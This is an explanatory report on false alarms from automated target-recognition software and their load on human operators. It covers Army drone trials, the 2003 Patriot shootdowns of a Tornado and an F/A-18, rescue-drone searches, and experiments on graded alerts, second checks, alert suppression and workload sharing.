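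By 2026, the laboratory had tried its software with an operational unit and was planning a flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* repeats the Army's statement that it trains the software on images from a range of environments to spot hidden or camouflaged targets, but gives no measured error rates and quotes only people who work for the laboratory. Varied training images should help, but in published tests a person in dull clothing often ranked below more than a dozen false candidates.

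Army units have also trained recognition software themselves. ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* quotes Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, as saying his soldiers spent a week training the software during trials of a new command system. If the training images came from the same ground as the trial, the software could perform better there than in an unfamiliar place. A unit at war might not have a week to collect new images.

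Some official accounts do include failures. At Project Convergence, an Army exercise for new technology, software located enemy targets and a person had to approve each one. AFCEA reported that the software for recognising air-defence artillery was considered "brittle", meaning it could fail when conditions changed. AFCEA didn't say whether the software mostly missed targets or raised false alarms, which would affect an operator differently.

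Douglas Matty, then director of the Army's AI task force, told Breaking Defense that having a person in the loop "is not a huge time sink". This is plausible for a single alert, which someone might check in a few seconds, but the total time over a mission depends on the number of alerts. At 7.5 seconds each, 20 alerts an hour would take two and a half minutes to check, and the 376 an hour that CSIRO Data61's robots raised in one competition run would take 47 minutes.

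All of these statements come from people who were developing or buying the software. The independent tests described earlier can't disprove the Army's claims, because they used different detectors, mostly on civilian images. But they do show that the claims lack figures for misses and false alarms on unfamiliar ground and for the time people spend checking alerts.

### The Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery

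Unlike the supervisor of a robot team, Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had few alerts to act on, but they had very little time to respond and strong reasons to believe each alert. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. Its main task during the invasion was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

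Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent a signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed both men on board the aircraft.

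The software's criteria were very broad because they covered many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. In detection terms, the threshold was too low for where the battery was operating.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A rescue drone can circle back to take more pictures of a doubtful spot, but a crew that expects a missile to hit its radar has good reason not to wait.

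The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The crew therefore had little preparation for recognising the false alarm, which could have saved the aircraft. Because they had followed the rules of engagement, it would be unfair to blame the accident simply on operator error.

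Several other safeguards also failed. The Tornado's identification equipment probably had a power fault that its crew couldn't see. The Patriot battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters through another battery and had a limited picture of the airspace. Better target classification, a working identification signal or a better radio link might each have prevented the accident.

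### Few false alarms among thousands of flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot units engaged, compared with about 41,000 coalition flights. The roughly 60 Patriot units in the area may have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a tiny chance of error each time could lead to a shootdown.

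Patriot units fired at nine real missiles and, in two incidents, shot down friendly aircraft. About 82% of their engagements (9 of 11) were against real threats, whereas only 7–17% of the alerts in the robot competition were real. Patriot's precision was much higher, but its errors had far worse consequences, so a single acceptable level of precision can't apply to every system.

The 82% covers only decisions to fire, so the software's own precision may have been lower. If the crews had correctly rejected nine out of every ten false threats, the two shootdowns would imply 20 false threats, and only 9 of 29 alerts, or 31%, would have been real. The Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't give the number of false threats the crews rejected, and the full report is classified.

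The board described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and wrote that crews were trained to trust the software. It accepted that this design would suit a heavy missile attack, when people could not keep up, but considered it poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

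### The second shootdown

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a human check, but it failed within days. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the clearest account. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for decades and later helped the Army study the accidents. He explains that in automatic mode, Patriot fires unless a person stops it. Commanders left batteries in this mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look.

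Patriot then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later traced to radar interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own radar detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

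The Defense Science Board says the aircraft was classified as a ballistic missile, but Hawley writes that the software had tracked something that wasn't there. If Hawley is right, the software hadn't mistaken the F/A-18 for anything, so better aircraft recognition would not have helped. The second look failed because it relied on an officer remembering, under pressure, that an order to get ready was also an order to fire.

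An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. He has some stake in this argument because he warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also identified training that encouraged trust in the system as part of the problem.

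An Army general later described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people do this job badly because they struggle to stay alert for long periods and to understand the situation well enough to overrule the software in time. In his view, a system whose crew has too little training is fully automatic in practice, even if someone is at the controls.

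After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but stopping a ballistic missile often left too little time to ask for permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out whether the restriction would have let one through. The Army later taught crews to question the software's classifications and added similar incidents to their training, though Hawley writes that it did not substantially lengthen the training.

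### Rescue searches after the flight

Rescue teams can often check alerts after the drone has landed, which gives them far more time than a Patriot crew or a robot supervisor has. In 2025, rescuers in the Italian Alps recovered a missing climber after software flagged spots in drone photographs for people to check. Successes like this show that the method can work, but judging how well it works in general requires knowing how many spots people had to check and how often similar searches find nobody.

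The search for Patricia Wu-Murad in Japan is a useful comparison because researchers published it even though the software produced no useful lead. The next table estimates how long it would take to check the alerts from the search's 18,759 images at three false-alarm rates measured in other tests, assuming 7.5 seconds per alert. It does not show the actual number of alerts in the search.

| False alarms per image | Total false alarms | Time to check them |
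|---|---|---|
| 1 in 26 images (clear photographs of actors) | about 720 | 1.5 hours |
| 1.7 per image (standard detector, new locations, better run) | about 31,500 | 66 hours |
| 3.6 per image (small detector, new locations) | about 67,700 | 141 hours |

Even the worst of these rates might save time, because a person who needed a minute to search each image without help would take about 313 hours to search the whole set. A rescue team can also divide the images among several people, which a single supervisor cannot do during a mission. The longer checking times are still a serious problem if the missing person may be alive, and saving time helps little if the software fails to flag the person.

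### Why false alarms seldom make the news

Newspapers usually report when a missing person is found, but not when searchers spend a weekend rejecting pictures of rocks. Suppose that rescue teams used the same software in 100 searches and it led them to someone in three. If newspapers covered only those three, readers would see a perfect record. They might also read about the one flagged spot that mattered in each search, but not about the hundreds of false alarms.

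Accounts of military trials have a similar bias, since they often come from officials responsible for the programme. Coffman called the Fort Carson trial "100% successful because we learned", a standard that almost any trial would meet. But he and his colleagues also openly described several faults, including trouble with target recognition on the move. A general remark about a fault is much less useful than a count, but armies have a reason to keep the counts secret, because an enemy who knew what the software tended to miss could exploit it.

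Accidents distort the record in the other direction. The Patriot shootdowns led to official inquiries because people died. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses during the 1991 Gulf War and similar incidents in later tests, none of which prompted the Army to fix the problem. The public record can therefore describe in detail the false alarms that operators accepted and may omit those they rejected.

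The hardest error to document occurs when an operator who has seen too many false alerts dismisses a real one. If a rescuer rejects a picture of a half-hidden person as another rock, the person stays missing and nobody may ever learn that the software was right. Competition organisers can count such mistakes because they know where they hid every object. A rescue team can count the false alarms it rejected, but it can count the people it overlooked only if someone later finds them and rechecks the pictures.

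## Tests of ways to reduce the operator's load

Designers can reduce the operator's load by removing false alarms, making each alert more informative or relieving the operator of some other work. A change may make the job quicker or more pleasant without helping operators find more targets, so tests should measure targets found as well as speed and comfort. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and stored images, and many of the participants were students.

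### Graded alerts

A graded alert shows how likely a target is, usually by colour, so the operator can respond to the most likely alerts at once and leave the doubtful ones. Grading is a coarse form of sorting alerts by score, which helps when the operator has too little time to check them all.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms in 1988 and compared a four-level version with a plain one. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, people who were also doing a difficult tracking task handled graded alarms better than plain ones, but their tracking did not improve.

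A later experiment had similar results. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students two jobs in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered supplies, which meant subtracting three-digit numbers, and decided whether to repair containers that the software flagged. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and the software flagged 68. One group got only red alerts, another got red and yellow, and a third got red, amber and yellow.

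The students couldn't inspect a container before deciding, so the number of correct repairs can be estimated from how many alerts of each colour they answered and how often alerts of that colour were correct. The last two columns of the table are estimates made this way.

| Alerts | Answered, of 68 | Faulty containers repaired | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38 | about 16 | about 22 |
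| Two colours | 28 | about 18 | about 10 |
| Three colours | 29 | about 20 | about 9 |

Students with either kind of graded alert made significantly fewer needless repairs. The groups did not differ significantly in how many faulty containers they missed or how many orders they completed.

Students using the three-colour system answered only 1 of the 34 yellow alerts. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the students may have treated yellow as no alert at all, in which case a plain alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. To test this, a later experiment with 60 students added a plain alarm that sounded only when the three-colour system would have shown amber or red. People using this alarm missed the fewest faults of any group, even though the alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems did. This is probably because people answer alarms they trust. An alarm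 with this threshold would sound about 34 times per 100 containers, and a student who always answered it would repair about 23 faulty ones.

Wickens and Colcombe found that graded alerts, which had three levels, were no better than alerts with two. Their student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft, and an alert warned them of possible conflicts. In the first experiment, with 12 pilots, graded alerts sped up responses when the joystick task was easy and slowed them when it was hard.

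The grades in these experiments may have given the pilots too little information. The next table shows the share of alerts at each level that were real, calculated from the published counts for the pilots.

| Experiment | Plain alert | Top level | Middle level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, two colours | 43% | 88% | none | 29% |
| Chemical plant, three colours | 43% | 88% | 50% | 18% |
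| Pilots, first experiment | 78% | 81% | 48% | none |
| Pilots, second experiment | 72% | 71% | 50% | none |

In the chemical plant, a red alert in the graded systems was twice as likely to be right as a plain alert. The pilots' top-level alert was hardly more reliable than a plain one, and their middle-level alert was right no more than half the time. The pilots could also see the traffic, so they needed the grades less.

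A search drone's operator can also look at the picture, and the top alert level may be much less reliable than in either experiment. Suppose the detector from the earlier calculation raises 407 alerts an hour and marks the 45 highest-scoring ones red. About 10% of the red alerts would be real, compared with 0.8% of the rest. The marking would help operators decide what to check first, but with so many false red alerts, they might stop hurrying to answer them.

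### A second check before the operator

Another way to remove false alarms is to check each alert automatically before the operator sees it. This check could use a larger network, another sensor or another pass by the robot. It helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the original detector.

chance that both are wrong = chance that the first is wrong × chance that the second is wrong when the first is

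Multiplying the false-alarm probabilities of two checks, measured in separate tests, gives the probability that both raise a false alarm only if the checks make their errors independently.

The hypothetical drone detector flags 40 of 50 dummies and raises 359 false alarms in an hour. A second check could review these detections, accepting 90% of the dummies and 10% of the empty views. If its errors are independent of the detector's, 36 dummies and about 36 false alarms would remain. The false-alarm probability would fall from 2% to 0.2%, but recall would also fall, from 80% to 72%.

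Suppose that half of the false alarms come from rocks shaped like people, which the second check accepts as readily as it accepts dummies. The second check would then let through about 180 false alarms, five times as many as the simple multiplication predicts. In the table, the operator has 15 minutes, needs 7.5 seconds per alert and checks the alerts in random order.

| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alarms | Time to check all | Dummies found in 15 minutes |
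|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 40 | 359 | 50 min | 12 |
| Second check, independent errors | 36 | 36 | 9 min | 36 |
| Second check, half of the false alarms shared | 36 | 180 | 27 min | 20 |
| Detector alone, higher threshold | 36 | about 186 | 28 min | 19 |

The second check discards four dummies, but if its errors are independent of the first check's, the operator finds three times as many dummies as without it, because there is time to look at every alert. If the checks share half of their false alarms, adding the second is barely better than raising the detector's threshold, which needs no extra check. A second check identical to the first would remove no false alarms, because it would accept everything the first had flagged.

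Developers need to test a second check on the first check's false alarms, not on ordinary images. Steiniger's sonar test effectively did this with stored images, and the second network let through about a fifth of the first network's false alarms.

A vision-language model, a large network that can answer written questions about a picture, could also do the second check. Its broader training might help it recognise a tree stump that a small detector mistakes for a person. But it would use the same pixels, so it may also fail on pictures that are too dark or blurred for the detector.

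A different type of sensor is more likely to make different mistakes. A rock warmed by the sun may look like a person in a thermal image but like a rock in a colour photograph. But at night the colour camera might detect nothing, and a rule requiring both sensors to agree would then reject every person.

The robot can also take a second look from a better position. In a simulation with four drones, an operator judged whether the letter on a van was a Y, which marked a target, or a V. Software then chose 12 of every 20 vans for another look, based on the operator's answer, how good the first view had been and how often that operator made mistakes in similar conditions. With the second looks, the operator wrongly called a van a target almost eight times less often and missed about a third fewer targets.

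The operator and two others who also improved were all members of the research team, and half of the vans were targets. The second looks improved accuracy but added work, because the operator had to make 32 judgements for every 20 vans.

If the software evaluates the second look itself, as it does for doubtful alerts in Barr and colleagues' simulation, the second look takes up flying time instead of the operator's time. If the drone carrying the hypothetical detector circled for 20 seconds at each of the 399 alerts from an hour of searching, the second looks would take more than two hours, so a team could use them for only a few selected alerts.

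### Learning which alerts to suppress

Operators reject the same kinds of false alarm again and again. In *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) suggest that software for detecting robot faults could show every alert at first, learn which ones the operator dismisses, and then stop showing similar ones. They present this as an alternative to raising the alarm threshold, which can hide a true alarm that occurs only once. Computer security researchers had explored such methods, but Gupta and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seriously applied them to robots. Their paper does not include a test with operators.

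Learned suppression could hide rare true alarms too. Suppose 1.8% of alerts are real, as with the detector from the earlier arithmetic at its middle threshold. Any run of 50 alerts then has about a 40% chance of containing no real target. Software that hid a type of alert after 50 dismissals in a row would often hide a type that was just as likely to be real as any other. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 250 dismissals in a row, or more than half an hour's worth of alerts.

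The dismissals can also be wrong. In the undersea experiment by Smith and colleagues, trained searchers rejected about 20% of the correct cues. Software trained on such dismissals would learn to hide some real targets, and the searchers could not correct it because they would never see those alerts. Designers could reduce the risk by showing a random sample of the hidden alerts or by keeping all of them for review after the mission. Hiding repeated alerts about one rock would also be safer than hiding alerts about everything that looks like it.

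A milder approach is to make some alerts less noticeable. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, tested this with 24 engineering students who watched simulated plant readings and kept a water tank at the right level. The software muted an alarm's sound and showed only a yellow outline if the student had looked at the reading at least twice in the seconds before the alarm and the reading's behavior had made the alarm predictable.

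The students preferred the quieter alarms but did not control the tank significantly better with them. These alarms were also expected rather than false. A drone operator who is already looking at a flagged spot may not need a loud alert about it, but an eye tracker can't show whether the operator has noticed a person lying there.

### Robots that prompt fewer needless interventions

Operators also raise false alarms when they step in to help a robot that doesn't need it. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, tried to prevent this by changing how robots steer. A robot's safe set is the set of positions and headings from which it can still avoid every obstacle. A robot that turns only at the edge of this set never hits an obstacle it has detected, but a person who underestimates how quickly it turns will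 expect a crash and intervene.

McPherson and colleagues let each participant drive a simulated robot for a minute, then showed them robots heading for an obstacle and recorded where they stepped in. Software used these points to estimate how sharply the participant believed the robot could turn and how much margin they wanted. The robots could then turn before reaching the place where the participant would usually worry.

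In the main test, simulated robots crossed a screen with ten obstacles and had a 20% chance of failing to detect each one they approached. The participant had to judge from a robot's movement whether it had detected the obstacle, and remove the obstacle if not. Each removal deducted half as many points as a crash. Participants made an average of 12.5 needless removals per trial when robots turned at the last safe moment, 7.3 when robots used the learned margin, and 4.7 when robots treated every obstacle as twice its real size.

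Both reductions were statistically significant, but the difference between the learned margin and the generic wide berth was not, so the experiment doesn't show that learning each person's habits is worth the extra effort. The learned margin could also be improved, because it was set at the average point where the person stepped in, and people step in earlier than that about half the time.

The analysis covered only 11 people, all under 30. Their trust in the robots did not rise significantly, and the results did not establish that the teams performed better. Wide berths also lengthen a robot's route, which could matter on a search with limited battery life.

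The idea could still be useful on a real mission, because a supervisor who doesn't need to help robots that are working properly has more time for alerts. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) say in *Attune* that designers have little evidence on which other behaviours attract or release an operator's attention. Their tool tracks people's eyes while they watch videos of two robots, then prompts them to explain why they looked from one to the other. Attention patterns varied between people, so the same movement may reassure one operator and distract another.

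### Adapting to measured workload

Some systems change the demands they place on the operator according to how busy the operator seems. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, tested a system that estimates workload from sensor data. A chest strap measures heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone records how fast and loudly the operator speaks. Every five seconds, neural networks use the last 30 seconds of data to estimate the load on the operator's thinking, vision, hearing, speech and body. The software adds these estimates, and another network predicts how well the operator will perform a minute later.

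If three estimates in a row show overload, or the predicted performance is too low, the software takes over the tasks the person isn't currently doing. It gives them back when workload drops or predicted performance is high. It can also change how information reaches the person, for example by replacing a sound with a visual signal when they are already listening to something.

Eighteen people tried a simulated flight task in which they walked between four screens to steer, correct faulty gauges, manage fuel and answer radio calls. Ten had no help from the system. The other eight used the full system for half of the session. For the other half, four had only its automation and four had only its changes to communication. The table shows the results during periods of overload.

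| | No help | Automation only | Communication only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (0–1) | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Faulty lights and gauges corrected | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Time with fuel at the right level | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |

People with any version of the system performed better overall and rated their workload lower during overload than those without it, but ratings of the whole session were almost identical. The full version did worse than either part alone, possibly because the groups were small.

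The scores also make the system look somewhat better than it was. Overall performance included only the tasks a person was doing at the time, so automating a task could change which tasks were counted. People could answer radio calls by speaking instead of using a mouse, but the software only detected that they were talking and treated any speech as a correct answer. The test also assumed that the software could always identify which task a person was doing, which would be difficult on a real mission.

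Timing is another difficulty. If the software switches tasks back and forth too often, the operator has to keep working out who is doing what, which adds to the load. If it reacts too slowly, the busy period may end before it helps. Heard and colleagues conclude that the right speed probably depends on the task and that designers need data from real use to choose it.

The experiment did not involve searching for targets or changing an alert threshold. Raising the threshold for a busy operator could hide real targets, because the operator may be busy when the robots have found many of them. In the earlier arithmetic, an operator with 15 minutes an hour for alerts can check 120, of which about six are real. If the robot then reaches a crash site and passes 100 people in an hour instead of 10, it raises about 173 alerts at the same threshold, 59 of them real, and checking them takes almost 22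 minutes.

Software that raised the threshold to bring the number of alerts back to 120 would hide about 53, and six or seven of those would be real people. That is about 12% of the hidden alerts, compared with 5% of the alerts the operator sees in an ordinary hour. If the operator has only 15 minutes, a higher threshold is still better than checking 120 of the 173 alerts at random. But an extra seven minutes would let the operator check the hidden alerts too, and these are more likely than usual to be real, so the software should first try to free the operator from other work. It should also keep any alerts it hides so that someone can check them later.

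### Sharing the work

A team with two operators can move work from the busier one to the other. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (Jo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 32 people working in pairs. Small robots drove along a corridor and sent video of the rooms they passed. Participants clicked on any video that showed an abnormal object, such as a skeleton. They gained one point for a correct click and lost three for a wrong one.

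In one condition, each person watched a fixed number of videos. In the others, software moved videos from one person to the other between 100-second rounds. It estimated workload from the participants' own ratings, from sensors that recorded brain activity, pulse and facial movements, or from both.

| How the software divided the videos | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 372 |
| By participants' own ratings | 376 |
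| By sensors | 404 |
| By both | 402 |

Teams scored about 8% higher when the software used the sensors. But the evidence is weak. The overall difference between conditions had a p-value just under 0.10, which met the threshold Jo and colleagues had set because the study was exploratory, but not the usual 0.05. The scores also combine objects found with penalties for wrong clicks, so they don't show whether the teams found more objects.

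Two people can also check the same alerts. Suppose each accepts 80% of real alerts and 24% of false ones, about the rates in the undersea experiment, and that their mistakes are independent. The next table applies these rates to the 40 real and 359 false alerts from the hypothetical drone detector.

| Rule for reporting a target | Dummies reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 32 | 86 |
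| Either of two people accepts | 38 | 152 |
| Both people accept | 26 | 21 |

If either person can accept an alert, the pair recovers six of the eight dummies that one person would reject, but nearly doubles the false reports. If both must agree, they remove three-quarters of the false reports but miss six more dummies than one person would. Real reviewers would probably disagree less often than this, because the same dark shape can mislead both.

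Having two people review every alert takes twice as much of the team's time. When there are more alerts than one person can check, dividing them so that somebody looks at each one is usually better. A second opinion is more useful for alerts that the first reviewer found hard to judge. Porat and colleagues found that dividing the alerts also takes some coordination.

### Showing how reliable the alerts are

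Operators might use alerts better if they knew how often the software was right. According to Wiczorek and Meyer, a person and an alarm together often separate real events from false ones less well than the alarm would alone.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, designed an experiment with target recognition software that finds mines in sonar images. Participants searched the images without the software, then with it at a lower and a higher false-alarm rate. Only one of two groups knew that the rate had changed. This separates the effect of false alarms from the effect of knowing that their rate has changed, which matters because software settings often change without the operator's knowledge.

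The chemical-plant experiment shows that accurate information doesn't guarantee good decisions. After a practice session, Wiczorek and colleagues told the students exactly how often each kind of alert was right. Those with plain alerts knew that 43% were real but answered 56% of them. Since a needless repair and a missed fault lost them the same number of points, they would have done better to ignore every plain alert. In a rescue, ignoring the alerts would be a bad policy, because a miss does far more harm than a needless check. Operators therefore need to know how to weigh the two errors as well as how often the software is right.

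The choice of which accuracy figure to show operators also affects how they treat alerts. An operator told that the invented drone detector is "98% reliable" might accept far too many alerts, while one told that its precision is 10% might dismiss them too quickly. Precision measured in an earlier test could also mislead operators, since it may not hold on a new mission.

The software could instead calculate precision from the current mission, but most missions contain too few targets for a stable figure. CoSTAR's operator saw four real objects among 52 alerts in the prize run, and one real object more or fewer would have changed the precision from 8% to 10% or 6%. The calculation would also depend on the operator's decisions. If the operator wrongly rejected real targets, the displayed precision would fall and seem to justify rejecting more.
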